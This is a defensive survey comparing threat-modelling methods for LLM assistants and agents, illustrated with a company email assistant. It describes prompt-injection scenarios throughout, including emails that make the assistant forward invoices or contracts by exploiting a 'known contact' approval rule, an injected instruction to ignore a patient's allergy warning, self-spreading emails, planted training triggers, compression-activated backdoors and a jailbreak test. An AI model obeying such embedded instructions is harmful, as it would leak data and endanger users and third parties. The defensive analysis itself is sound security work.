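STRIDE is better than ATLAS at revealing faults that need no elaborate attack. With it, the company asked what would happen if an employee denied having requested a message. An analyst who follows an outside attacker through ATLAS has little reason to ask that, although logging, one of the mitigations, would help settle the dispute. The same analyst could also miss that document search shows salary files to any employee who looks for them. Neither method would reveal that the supplier's price had been misread.

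Both passes could also miss a flaw that exists only in this company's design. Suppose employees grow tired of approving every message, so the company lets the assistant send attachments without approval to any address it has written to before. A stranger emails a question about opening hours and gets an answer, which makes the stranger a known contact. A second email with a hidden instruction can then get the assistant to send a contract without anyone's approval. MITRE could easily record the theft as prompt injection followed by exfiltration through a tool, both of which are already in ATLAS. But the fault was in the approval rule, and to find it beforehand, somebody had to trace how an address becomes a known contact and check whether a stranger could make that happen.

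## PHANTOM-B and MAESTRO: two methods for practitioners

A team needs a method for examining its own system to find a fault like the one in the approval rule. STRIDE is one such method, but it predates language models. Of two recent attempts to fill the gap, one is brief and the other is detailed. PHANTOM-B is a list of eight reminders that fits on a wallet card. MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, and its fullest version has ten phases of analysis.

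### Eight prompts for people who call a model

*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) presents its list as a counterpart to STRIDE for the LLM parts of a system. According to *Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026), Shostack's consultancy developed the list with clients, including global banks, who wanted something faster to teach than the existing catalogues.

| Prompt | What it covers | In the email assistant |
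|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that gets the model to work for an attacker | A stranger's email makes it forward invoices |
| Hallucination | Output at odds with facts or common sense | It promises a delivery date that no message mentions |
| Anthropomorphization | People treat the model as a thinking being | The company expects it to obey "never send attachments outside" as a colleague would |
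| Non-explainability | Nobody can say why the model did something | A supplier disputes an order, and nobody knows why the assistant accepted the price |
| Training issues | Bad training data, accidental or planted | A phrase in an email triggers behaviour that someone planted in the model |
| Over-reliance | People accept output because checking it takes effort | Employees approve messages without reading them |
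| Missing security engineering | Ordinary security work that the team skipped | Document search ignores employees' access rights |
| Biases | Skewed output from data, training or instructions | It writes more curtly to suppliers with foreign names |

Anthropomorphization, the least familiar entry, affects how developers write system prompts. They write "do not do X" because a person would obey, but Shostack suspects that the words may just give X more weight. The email assistant's ban on outside attachments is this kind of instruction, and nothing in STRIDE would lead an analyst to question it.

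Shostack expects teams to find threats that are hard to file under one heading, and he accepts this because the prompts are not meant as categories. If a hostile email succeeds because an employee clicked yes without looking, it makes little difference whether the team records the threat as prompt injection or over-reliance, as long as it is recorded.

PHANTOM-B covers threats to those who call an LLM, whether they run it themselves or rent it, but not threats to those who train one. Callers can't change the training data, so PHANTOM-B's prompt on training issues mainly affects which model they choose. Choosing a large model doesn't remove the risk of poisoning, because in research Shostack cites, roughly 250 documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes.

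Shostack also leaves out defences on purpose, arguing that other documents cover them and that defences change faster than threats. The company would therefore need another source, perhaps OWASP's list, for how to address each finding. It would still need STRIDE, which Shostack applies to the whole system, because PHANTOM-B applies only to the model and the software around it.

### Seven layers and the attacks that cross them

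Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The table below maps the email assistant onto MAESTRO's layers and gives one threat from Huang's list for each layer where any applies.

| Layer | Part of the email assistant | Example of a threat |
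|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The hosted model | An attacker copies the model by querying it |
| 2. Data operations | Stored mail, document search, memory | Someone corrupts what document search retrieves |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Prompt-assembly code and its loop | A software library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The company's servers | An intruder moves from one server to the next |
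| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs and the approval screen | Logs expose confidential mail |
| 6. Security and compliance | Accounts, permissions, keys | None: Huang lists only threats to AI agents that do security work |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Employees, suppliers, strangers who write in | Someone manipulates the assistant into misusing its tools |

Huang sets out six steps. A team divides the system into the layers, looks for threats in each, and then looks for threats that cross between layers. It rates each threat by likelihood and impact, plans its responses, then puts them in place and keeps watching for new threats.

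The main reason to use the method is its third step, which covers threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure (layer 4) and plants false data in the agent's store (layer 2), which then corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1). An ATLAS case study describes a similar chain through someone else's system, whereas this step requires the team to work out the chain through its own.

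Huang lists 50 threats within layers and five across them, but prompt injection isn't among them. It appears only later in the article, as a risk of chatbots that accept almost any input. Later publications place it in different layers. Huang (2025), in *Threat Modeling OpenAI's Responses API with the MAESTRO Framework*, puts it in layer 3. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, put it in layer 1. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* puts an injection from a flight vendor's website in layer 7.

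Each choice of layer is defensible, because the hostile text comes from outside, influences the model and takes effect through the agent's tools. But if a company gave each layer to a different engineer, each might assume that another was handling the hostile email, and nobody would deal with it.

### What published applications show

Huang identified 32 threats within layers and 18 across them in his study of the Responses API, which developers use to build agents on OpenAI's models. He calls the study a theoretical exercise, but it usefully separates OpenAI's responsibilities from the customer's. For example, OpenAI has to deal with most infrastructure threats, while the customer can only monitor the service and plan for outages. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) applies the layers to Google's protocol for communication between agents.

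In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) attacked a working agent that monitors a computer network. They scored ten threats by multiplying likelihood, impact and exploitability, each rated from 1 to 3. Resource exhaustion received the maximum score of 27. They then tested this threat by replaying recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second, which noticeably slowed the agent's updates. In a second test, they poisoned the agent's memory by tampering with its log file.

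The paper concludes that the results support MAESTRO, but the tests show only that the agent was vulnerable. An analyst using STRIDE would also look for both problems, under denial of service and tampering. MAESTRO's layers also proved hard to apply consistently. Two of the paper's tables list different primary layers for memory manipulation, supply-chain compromise and multi-agent exploitation.

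Leath and Huang describe an automated version called TITO, which scans an agent's source code. On a sample agent with five tools, it took about three seconds to find 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. The most interesting result was a path from a user's message through the model to a tool that could run commands, with no permission check along it. An ordinary code scanner would flag the command but not the model's part in choosing it. TITO works mainly on layers 1 to 3 because source code contains little about how people use or supervise the agent. It also produced 204 recommendations, about 23 per threat, which would be a lot for a small team to read.

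Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, gives a sensible rule for when MAESTRO is worth the extra work. STRIDE is enough if an AI component only looks up records in an internal database and replacing it with ordinary software would leave the threats much the same. Once the agent can deal with outside vendors and company approvals, Bishop Fox recommends MAESTRO for a closer look and STRIDE for the wider system. The email assistant falls into the second group.

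### Shostack's ratings of the alternatives

Shostack's white paper compares PHANTOM-B with six alternatives: ATLAS, MAESTRO, two OWASP projects, Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) and a risk analysis for LLMs from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML). "Threat uniqueness" seems to mean how little a tool's threats overlap with one another or with those in older tools.

| Tool | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Threat uniqueness | Detail |
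|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHANTOM-B | Low | Low | High | Low |
| ATLAS | High | High | Medium | High |
| BIML risk analysis | High | High | High | High |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLMs | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Google SAIF | Medium | Low | High | High |
| MAESTRO | Very high | High | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |

Shostack is rating his own product against its rivals and doesn't explain how he arrived at the ratings, which may favour PHANTOM-B. It is the only tool he rates as low effort in both columns, though he concedes that it has the least detail.

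His treatment of MAESTRO is the weakest part. He did not evaluate its threats, its level of detail or whom it suits best, yet he rates it the hardest method to learn because it doesn't follow the four questions, a framework he has long promoted. But Huang's six steps address largely the same questions.

MAESTRO's supporters provide better evidence that it is hard to use. Leath and Huang write that most teams had read about the framework, "nodded along", and went back to the scanners they already used.

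### Both methods on the email assistant

A public playbook now expands MAESTRO into ten phases. It adapts OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) and includes a shorter procedure and an example similar to the email assistant. MAESTRO's *Worked Example* analyses a customer support agent with a hosted model, document search and access to customer records, and finds 18 threats. The comparison below uses the playbook because Huang's original article would miss more.

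| | PHANTOM-B | MAESTRO playbook |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes it forward invoices | Finds it | Finds it, and traces the path from the email through the model to the send-mail tool |
| It misreads a supplier's price | Finds it | Finds it |
| Employees approve messages without reading them | Finds it | Finds it, as reviewer fatigue |
| The company trusts a rule in the system prompt | Finds it | Probably misses it |
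| It treats some suppliers worse than others | Finds it | Probably misses it |
| Deleted personal data stays in document search | Misses it, unless someone thinks of it under missing security engineering | Finds it |
| Someone steals the key to the provider's service | Leaves it to STRIDE | Finds it |
| A stranger becomes a "known contact" and receives files without approval | Probably misses it | Likely to find it in the full version |
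| Time, according to its promoters | Under an hour | 30 minutes for the short version, much longer for all ten phases |
| Work left over | STRIDE for the rest of the system, and all defences | Discarding threats that don't apply |

The known-contact fault shows what the longer method can add. In the fourth phase of MAESTRO, a team lists every point where data or control passes between zones with different levels of trust, and writes down where the system trusts something without checking it. "Anyone we have written to before is safe" is one such assumption. PHANTOM-B's prompt on over-reliance might lead the team to ask why some messages need no approval, but not how an address gets onto the list. The listing step doesn't depend on MAESTRO's seven layers, so a team could borrow it and use PHANTOM-B for everything else.

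The two methods differ less in the time they take than their reputations suggest. Shostack, in *Why PHANTOM-B?*, says that a team can apply his list in under an hour. MAESTRO's *Quickstart* says its method identifies 10 to 15 threats in half an hour, including the time to describe the system. But it allows only ten minutes for a checklist of 27 possible threats. That leaves about 22 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to work out how a stranger's email could reach the send-mail tool.

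The full process takes far longer. The playbook recommends one to two hours just for the phase on attackers when a system has several agents, and 15 to 30 minutes when it has one. MAESTRO also lets a team with one agent skip threats such as collusion between agents. For a plain model call with no tools, memory or autonomy, MAESTRO's *Overview* calls the whole method "likely overkill".

Which omissions matter depends on the analyst's experience. PHANTOM-B compresses nearly all of conventional security into one prompt about missing security engineering. An experienced analyst will read that prompt and think of stolen keys and access rights, but a beginner may not think of anything. The beginner would get more from MAESTRO's lists, but would also find it harder than an experienced analyst to tell which entries to ignore.

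*ASTRIDE* (2025) takes a middle course by keeping STRIDE's six categories and adding a seventh for attacks specific to AI agents. It also uses AI models to analyse system diagrams automatically. Anyone who knows STRIDE can learn it easily, but a single extra category gives little help in thinking of particular attacks. The automated analysis also still needs a good diagram. Shostack recalls a student who called an LLM's diagram "pretty good" even though it had no trust boundaries.

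### Threats without an attacker

Hallucination, bias and over-reliance can cause harm even without an attacker. People disagree about whether they belong in a security threat model, and the answer affects who has to deal with them.

Shostack includes them because he starts from what can go wrong for the business. A biased model can give bad answers, make the company appear to give bad answers, or lead the company to break the law, for example when managers rely on the model to choose between job applicants. Huang is similarly broad in his study of the Responses API, where he lists outdated data as a threat to what an agent can do but marks the attack vector as not applicable. Bishop Fox also counts honest mistakes, such as when an employee writes a date in the American order and gets a flight on the wrong day.

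There is a good case for a narrower definition. The Threat Modeling Manifesto limits threat modelling to concerns about security and privacy. Security teams know how to restrict access and detect intruders, but they may not know how to measure whether a model treats suppliers fairly. Their tools don't fit that problem either, because CVSS scoring starts with where the attacker is. If every wrong answer counts as a security threat, a team could spend its hour on awkward wording and never examine the inbox.

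The three problems should not all be treated the same way. Over-reliance belongs in the threat model because attackers exploit it. A hostile email is much more dangerous when employees approve whatever the assistant proposes. Hallucination also belongs there, at least when the model's output leads to an action. An employee who checks the price and recipient before a message goes out can catch both an invented price and an invoice addressed to an attacker, so a team that left out hallucination would underestimate the value of that check.

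Bias is harder to fit into a threat model. As Shostack points out, it is a statistical departure from a baseline that people may dispute. An employee who approves messages one at a time could find each acceptable and never notice that certain suppliers always get the curt ones. Someone has to compare many replies, which is a different job from stopping an attack. A security team could reasonably record the problem and pass it to whoever tests the assistant's quality, if the company has such a person. In a small company, the threat-modelling meeting may be the only time anyone raises bias.

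### How the methods age

Shostack's claim that LLMs are "shockingly bad at math" was out of date when he published it in July 2026. That month, AFP reported that AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (*AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*).

The mistake doesn't invalidate the prompt, because a model that can solve olympiad problems may still misread a supplier's price. But if the company believed the white paper, it might carefully verify the assistant's sums and pay less attention to whether the figures came from the right email. The short list of prompts should last longer than its accompanying explanations, and Shostack has less to revise because he left out defences.

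MAESTRO's playbook has more to keep current. MAESTRO's *Changelog* (2026) lists 47 numbered threats and 12 further "blindspot" threats as of February 2026, and notes that one of its sources had already changed. Many of the threat numbers are the playbook's own and may come to differ from OWASP's. The playbook also links its layers to the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for LLM applications, matching the ninth entry, misinformation, to layers 1, 5 and 7. Since August, the ninth entry in OWASP's list has been weaknesses in document search. A team that looks up the old number in the new list will therefore check for document-search weaknesses in the layers that MAESTRO matched to misinformation.

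## Two research methods: scored attack paths and a 32-stage life cycle

A team that has listed its threats with PHANTOM-B or MAESTRO still has to decide which to deal with first and estimate how much a given safeguard would help. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) try to answer both questions by tracing whole attacks through an LLM system for healthcare, scoring them, and recalculating the scores with safeguards in place. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) examine when in a system's life each threat can enter. Both methods are more systematic than a list of prompts, but neither has much evidence to support it yet.

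### Trees for attackers and defenders

An attack tree has an attacker's goal at its root and divides it into smaller goals, down to single steps. An attack-defence tree adds countermeasures, which the analyst can attach to any node. *ADTool* (2013) describes such a tree as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker needs only one of the steps under an OR node, all of them under an AND node, and all of them in a fixed order under a sequential AND node.

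The healthcare system is a representative design for an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. A web application receives the question, and an orchestrator plans the work and calls tools, much like the loop in the email assistant. A healthcare platform supplies patient records, outside services translate text or look up medical facts, and the LLM writes the answer.

Nagaraja and Bahsi started from a data flow diagram and an earlier STRIDE analysis. They sorted the threats into conventional attacks (such as stolen passwords), attacks on the machine-learning model (such as poisoned training data) and conversational attacks (such as prompt injection). They then built one attack tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering in medical procedures, leaking patient records, and blocking access to those records.

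One attack path can combine all three kinds of threat. An attacker could break into badly configured storage, add fine-tuning examples that create a hidden trigger, and later include the trigger phrase in an ordinary question. An analyst who studied only the prompts would probably miss the first two steps.

But the quality of the trees is limited by the quality of the diagram. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), a companion study of the same system, draws eight trust boundaries and assumes that data flows inside a boundary are secure. In the first diagram of the email assistant, the arrow from the inbox to the prompt crossed no boundary, so this assumption would have excluded the most important attack.

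### One path through the healthcare system

Suppose an attacker wants the assistant to recommend penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

1. Malware on a clinician's computer adds an instruction to a question before it leaves the machine.
2. The web application accepts the question, because the clinician's session is genuine, and passes it to the orchestrator.
3. The orchestrator's planner puts the text into a prompt along with the patient's record.
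4. The LLM follows the added instruction to ignore the allergy warning.
5. The web application shows the recommendation to the clinician.

The method scores the first step, as a *precondition*, and the injection itself, as the *execution*. Each gets the exploitability part of a CVSS 3.1 score, which measures how easy an attack is. The values come from a published flaw that resembles the step. Impact enters only once, at the goal, because a hijacked session can serve several goals and counting the damage at every step would inflate the total. The scores combine as follows:

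- For alternative steps, take the highest exploitability, since the attacker will choose the easiest.
- For steps that are all necessary, take the lowest, since the hardest one limits the attacker.
- For a set of preconditions P followed by an execution step V, the path scores min(E(P), E(V\*)).

V\* is the execution step with its attack complexity adjusted. Its complexity is low if most of the preconditions have low complexity, and high otherwise, including when there is a tie.

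The tree has five alternative preconditions for prompt injection. The last column shows each one's exploitability after Nagaraja and Bahsi apply the safeguard beside it.

| How the attacker reaches the prompt | Before | Safeguard | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacks a user's account | 2.84 | Multi-factor authentication and short-lived sessions | 0.71 |
| Hijacks a user's computer | 3.89 | Sessions tied to an approved device | 1.62 |
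| Is a legitimate user with bad intentions | 2.84 | Permissions limited by role | 1.23 |
| Steals a session key or service key | 2.07 | Keys with narrower permissions | 0.90 |
| Intercepts the web session | 2.22 | Stricter encryption and certificate checks | 1.62 |

Before any safeguards are applied, the easiest precondition to meet is the hijacked computer, so E(P) is 3.89. Four of the five preconditions have low complexity, so the injection's complexity stays low and it also scores 3.89, as does the path as a whole. A high loss of integrity adds an impact of 3.60, and the total rounds up to 7.5, which is rated "high".

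### What the safeguards do to the score

Defenders can make the preconditions harder to meet, put guardrails on the execution step, or do both. Nagaraja and Bahsi split the first strategy into hardening one precondition and hardening all, which gives four scenarios. Their cost scale runs from 1 to 4 and reflects engineering effort, infrastructure, daily operation and inconvenience to users.

| Scenario | E(P) | E(V\*) | Path | Base score | Cost level |
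|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Harden one precondition (the user's computer) | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Guardrails on execution only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all five, and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Protecting the computer alone achieves little because the attacker can hijack an account instead. The guardrails, which clean up incoming text and separate instructions from data, achieve more and can cost less. Human approval of high-impact actions, the most expensive safeguard, doesn't lower the score once the attack's preconditions are hard to meet.

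Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this last result an advantage because it helps a team avoid paying twice for the same reduction. Taking the minimum is a sensible way to find the weakest part of a defence, but the result follows from that choice of calculation. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past the preconditions and then a 30% chance of getting past the approver. If the two are independent, the attack succeeds 9% of the time. Taking the minimum would give 30%, as if the approver weren't there.

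The complexity rule causes a more serious problem. The email assistant certainly has a sixth precondition that could be added to the tree, which is that anyone can send it a message. This needs no account, click or special conditions, so it scores 3.89. With it added and the safeguards applied to the original five, three of the six preconditions have high complexity and three have low. The tie counts as high, so the injection's score falls to 2.22 and the base score drops from 7.5 to 5.9, even though a stranger with an email account encounters none of the new safeguards. The tie rule therefore errs towards making the system look safer, although Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative.

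The company would also reach a different conclusion about human approval. It can't stop strangers from writing in, so the attack's preconditions stay easy to meet. With guardrails on the execution step, the path scores 5.9, and adding human approval lowers the score to 5.3. Logging and monitoring wouldn't lower the score, because the method deliberately leaves out safeguards that limit damage without making the attack harder.

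### Rough inputs behind exact scores

Across the three trees, 13 of the 15 main branches score exactly 7.5 before any safeguards. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they chose attacks an outsider can carry out over a network and gave each goal one kind of high impact, which left little room for the CVSS scores to differ. They knew of earlier research showing that CVSS scores vary too little between individual LLM attacks, and argued that scoring whole paths would separate them better, but for the unprotected system it mostly didn't. They reply that the change in a score matters more than the score itself. That is fair when a team is choosing safeguards for one path, but the team still can't tell from the scores which of the 13 paths to work on first.

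The inputs are also less precise than two decimal places imply. The stand-in for direct prompt injection is a flaw in EmailGPT, an AI email service, described in NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail*. It is a close match. The stand-in for indirect injection is a flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building LLM applications, that lets an attacker run code through a crafted email. The supplier disputes this flaw and blames code that a user wrote, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-46059 Detail*.

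The analysts used three flaws to represent the hijacked clinician's computer, but one of them is a memory error in Ivanti's gateway products, which are not clinicians' computers. NVD's *CVE-2025-22457 Detail* lists two CVSS ratings for this flaw, one with low attack complexity and one with high. If the analysts had used only this flaw and taken the high-complexity rating, the whole path would have scored 6.5 instead of 7.5.

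In the companion study, the same researchers assessed the same system on a different scale, rating likelihood from 1 to 5 according to the skill and medical knowledge an attacker would need. Prompt injection scored 4, interception of the web session 3, and model tampering and orchestration errors 2 to 3. Under CVSS, prompt injection, model tampering and orchestration errors all scored 3.89, and interception scored lowest at 2.22. A hospital could therefore rank model tampering near the top or the bottom of its list, depending on which paper it followed.

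Part of the trouble is that the scales measure different things. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) examines how to specify a question so that a tree can be used to answer it unambiguously. The CVSS values measure something like how easy a step is, but Nagaraja and Bahsi use them to estimate how likely an attack is, which is a different question.

The attack tree is useful even without numerical scores because it shows which safeguards apply to several attacks. If it does include scores, anyone who disagrees with one can find the assumption behind it and change it. A small company could draw the path from a stranger's email to the send-mail tool and mark where it could interrupt the attack, without scoring anything.

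### Stages divided by attack surface

An attack path shows how someone could move through a finished system, but some of the damage may have occurred long before the system was finished. Batzolis and colleagues argue that existing life-cycle models are poor at revealing this because they divide stages where the engineering workflow or the regulation changes, and so merge activities that face different attackers.

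Some life-cycle models, for example, treat supervised fine-tuning and alignment as a single stage. In fine-tuning, developers train the language model on pairs of instructions and answers, and the people who assemble the pairs could plant malicious ones. In alignment, developers adjust the model's behaviour using people's rankings of its answers. A dishonest evaluator could corrupt those rankings, and a check on the instruction pairs would not catch this.

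The researchers therefore start a new stage wherever there is a material change in who can attack, what an attacker could reach, or how the attacker would get access to it. They call this a guiding heuristic, not a formal procedure. It produces 32 stages in four layers. The researchers treat 13 of those stages as separate for the first time.

| Layer | Stages | Newly separated |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 6 | Annotation, synthetic data, data provenance |
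| Model | 9 | Alignment, optimisation, signing, red teaming |
| Distribution | 5 | Updates, lists of a model's components and origins |
| Application | 12 | Use of several models, input validation, control of agents' permissions, decommissioning |

Few of these activities are new, as the paper acknowledges, but listing them separately can reveal threats. Optimisation, for instance, includes compressing a model to make it cheaper to run. An attacker can prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves after compression, so a team that tested it only before compression would miss the problem.

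The company with the email assistant controls little outside the application layer, but two of the new stages in that layer would help it. The stage for agents' permissions covers actions that are each permitted but together do something forbidden, as in the "known contact" flaw. The decommissioning stage covers whether the key to the provider's service will still work after the company retires the assistant, which the earlier passes over the assistant did not address.

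Besides the 32 stages, the model has 12 operational functions and nine governance categories, making 53 items in all. Batzolis and colleagues concede this is a lot, and suggest that organisations start with the four layers and the three points where responsibility passes from one layer to the next.

### Which stages the rules reach

Batzolis and colleagues also mapped provisions from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 onto the life cycle. They sorted the provisions into those that shape decisions, such as what data to collect, and those that produce evidence, such as logs and technical documents. Of 33 provisions tied to a particular part of the life cycle, 11 fall in the data and model layers, and ten of those shape decisions. The other 22 come later in the life cycle, and all of them produce evidence.

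The paper describes a gap in outside checking. When a data team hands its records to the model developers, no external mechanism verifies that the records are complete. An organisation could then meet every later requirement with a model whose training data nobody outside had examined. The deployer, at the end of the life cycle, becomes accountable for a system whose early decisions it usually can't see. The paper doesn't identify particular stages that no provision covers. It maps provisions to layers, so it doesn't settle whether model signing, for example, has its own rule.

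This worry is plausible, and the company renting a model for its email assistant is in that position. The split between early decisions and later evidence is less convincing. The paper classes human oversight as an evidence-producing provision, yet deciding who must approve an outgoing email is a design choice. Two of the 11 early provisions are duties on makers of general-purpose models, and the paper elsewhere describes those duties as evidence-producing. By that description, at most nine of the 11 shape decisions, not ten. The researchers accept that other analysts might place some provisions differently, but they expect the overall pattern to hold.

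### The Tartu model and its jailbreak test

Karagjaur's (2025) master's thesis from the University of Tartu, *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, starts from what an organisation wants to protect. It distinguishes seven business assets, such as training data and users' input, from seven system assets, the components that hold or process them. It links these assets to 24 threats from a literature review, and each threat to security requirements and countermeasures.

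Karagjaur validated the model in two ways. The first compared its seven system assets with the components of Mistral Small 3.1, a language model whose weights anyone can download. A full match scored 1 and a partial match 0.5. Six components matched fully and the training system partially, which gives 6.5 ÷ 7, or about 0.93. This "completeness" score measures how well the assets in the diagram match the components of a real system, not whether the list of threats is complete. The training system was only a partial match because Mistral had published little about it. The thesis then mistakenly treats threats to training as inapplicable, although an attacker could poison training data whether or not the developer documents the process.

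The second was an experiment. Karagjaur drew 100 jailbreak prompts at random from a public collection and removed 27 that needed an image. Karagjaur then gave the model the remaining 73 prompts twice, once without and once with Mistral's optional guardrail, a system prompt that encourages safer behaviour. The model produced harmful output for 57 prompts (78%) without the guardrail and 51 (70%) with it.

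The experiment shows that this model was easy to jailbreak in April 2025 and that the guardrail was far from sufficient. The improvement of six prompts is less certain, because each prompt ran only once per setting and a model's answers vary between runs. More importantly, the result doesn't validate the threat model. Jailbreaks were already well known, and Karagjaur could have run the same test without the diagrams. To validate the method, a test would have to show that people who use it find threats they would otherwise miss.

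### Testing a method on someone else's system

Such tests are scarce, and neither of the 2026 papers includes one. Nagaraja and Bahsi plan to ask healthcare and security experts to check their earlier risk assessment. Batzolis and colleagues present three past attacks only as illustrations and leave validation to a later study. Designers who choose the example themselves tend to pick one that suits their method, and they know the method far better than a new user would.

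The closest thing to an independent trial is *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). It applied three published methods to a system much like the email assistant, a small company's software that reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports. The paper compared the threats each method found with OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications. Nine of the ten categories applied to the system, and all three methods missed five of them: supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and misinformation. One method, based on STRIDE, also missed prompt injection.

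Excessive agency is the most worrying omission, because a system's agency determines what a successful injection can do. But the study covered only one system, and the researchers applied the methods themselves and had to judge which threats matched which category. Seven of the company's developers rated the methods after reading a report on the results. They preferred ThreatFinderAI, the only one of the three with its own software tool, and asked for templates and a link to the ticketing system they already used. Their ratings show what might persuade a small company to try a method, but they don't measure how well its staff would use it.

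Comparing a method with OWASP's list also can't show that the method missed a threat the list omits. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, propose testing methods on programs deliberately built with known flaws. The analyst sees only the design, and the score is the share of known flaws that the identified threats cover.

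They tried this with Microsoft's threat modelling tool, which uses STRIDE, and their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses an LLM. On a practice banking application with 63 flaws, Microsoft's tool covered 35 and missed all ten in the AI customer support feature. ThreMoLIA covered 58 when the researchers combined the results of two prompting set-ups. This is good evidence that STRIDE needs supplementing, but weaker evidence for ThreMoLIA, because its developers ran the comparison and the measure doesn't penalise irrelevant threats. A tool that listed every attack in ATLAS might score very well but take a small team weeks to review.

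Planted flaws could still make a fair test if the people planting them had no stake in the methods. They could design an email assistant with the "known contact" rule and a dozen other flaws, give the design to several teams using different methods, and record how many flaws each team found, how many false leads it followed and how many hours it spent.

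## NIST's taxonomy and its unfinished control sets

To score a trial like this, the organisers would have to decide whether one team's "goal hijack" and another team's "prompt injection" were the same finding. Common names for attacks would help, and NIST has tried to supply them in its taxonomy. Separately, a planned series of NIST control overlays will select safeguards against the attacks, and a profile of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework describes the results an organisation should aim for. A company can use the taxonomy now, but by late October 2026 NIST had not published the overlays for language models and agents.

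### Stage, goal, capability and knowledge

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, treat predictive AI, which classifies things or forecasts events, separately from generative AI, which includes LLMs. They sort attacks on generative AI in four ways:

- By life-cycle stage. An attacker can strike during training, which includes fine-tuning, or after deployment.
- By goal. The attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong results (an integrity violation), extract private information, or get round the owner's restrictions on what it may produce (misuse).
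- By capability. The attacker may control some of the training data, change the model itself, or send it queries. An attacker with *resource control* can alter something that the model will read, such as a web page.
- By knowledge. The attacker knows everything about the model in a white-box attack, little or nothing in a black-box attack, and something in between in a grey-box attack.

The table sorts five attacks on the email assistant in this way, with NIST's number for each type of attack.

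| Attack on the email assistant | Stage | Goal | Capability | NIST number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes it forward invoices | Deployment | Privacy | Resource control | NISTAML.015 |
| A stranger's email makes it misreport a competitor's price | Deployment | Integrity | Resource control | NISTAML.015 |
| A stranger's email sets it a long, pointless task before each answer | Deployment | Availability | Resource control | NISTAML.015 |
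| An employee talks it into writing something its provider forbids | Deployment | Misuse | Query access | NISTAML.018 |
| Someone plants false examples in mail that the company uses for fine-tuning | Training | Integrity | Training data control | NISTAML.013 |

The first three attacks share the identifier NISTAML.015 because they are all indirect prompt injection, but they need different safeguards. Restricting the send-mail tool would protect the invoices but wouldn't correct the false price, and a spending limit would stop only the pointless task. A team that records only the identifier still has to work out what it needs to protect.

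The capabilities are probably the most useful part for a small company, because a team can ask who has each one. For example, anyone who knows the company's email address has resource control over the assistant. A team that asked this early would have noticed that the first diagram lacked a trust boundary between the inbox and the prompt.

Attackers who can't inspect a closed model's weights can still develop hostile text on an open model, and Vassilev and colleagues report that some of these attacks also work on closed models. They describe a hostile email that tells an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts, and so spreads like a worm. A flaw in the company's assistant could therefore also harm the company's suppliers.

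The taxonomy also reviews safeguards. Some developers use a second LLM to detect hostile text, but attackers can fool that model too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the first. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using several LLMs with different permissions, so that a successful injection does less damage. In the email assistant, one model without tool access could read strangers' messages and pass on only a price and a date in a fixed format. Another model, which never sees the original message, could then draft the reply.

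NIST leaves two large groups of problems out of the taxonomy. The first is conventional attacks, such as breaking into the server that runs the assistant, which NIST assigns to older cybersecurity taxonomies. The second is failures without an attacker, such as a misread price. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, does recognise incidents without an attacker, in which an agent breaks its operator's rules by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

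### What the November draft adds on agents

The 2025 edition devotes only two paragraphs specifically to agent security and describes research on it as still in its early stages.

On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102, which focuses on attacks on agents and safeguards against them. It still sorts attacks by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. The main addition to the reference scheme is a separate index of attacks on agents, which NIST says will allow more precise references. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December, so the index may still change.

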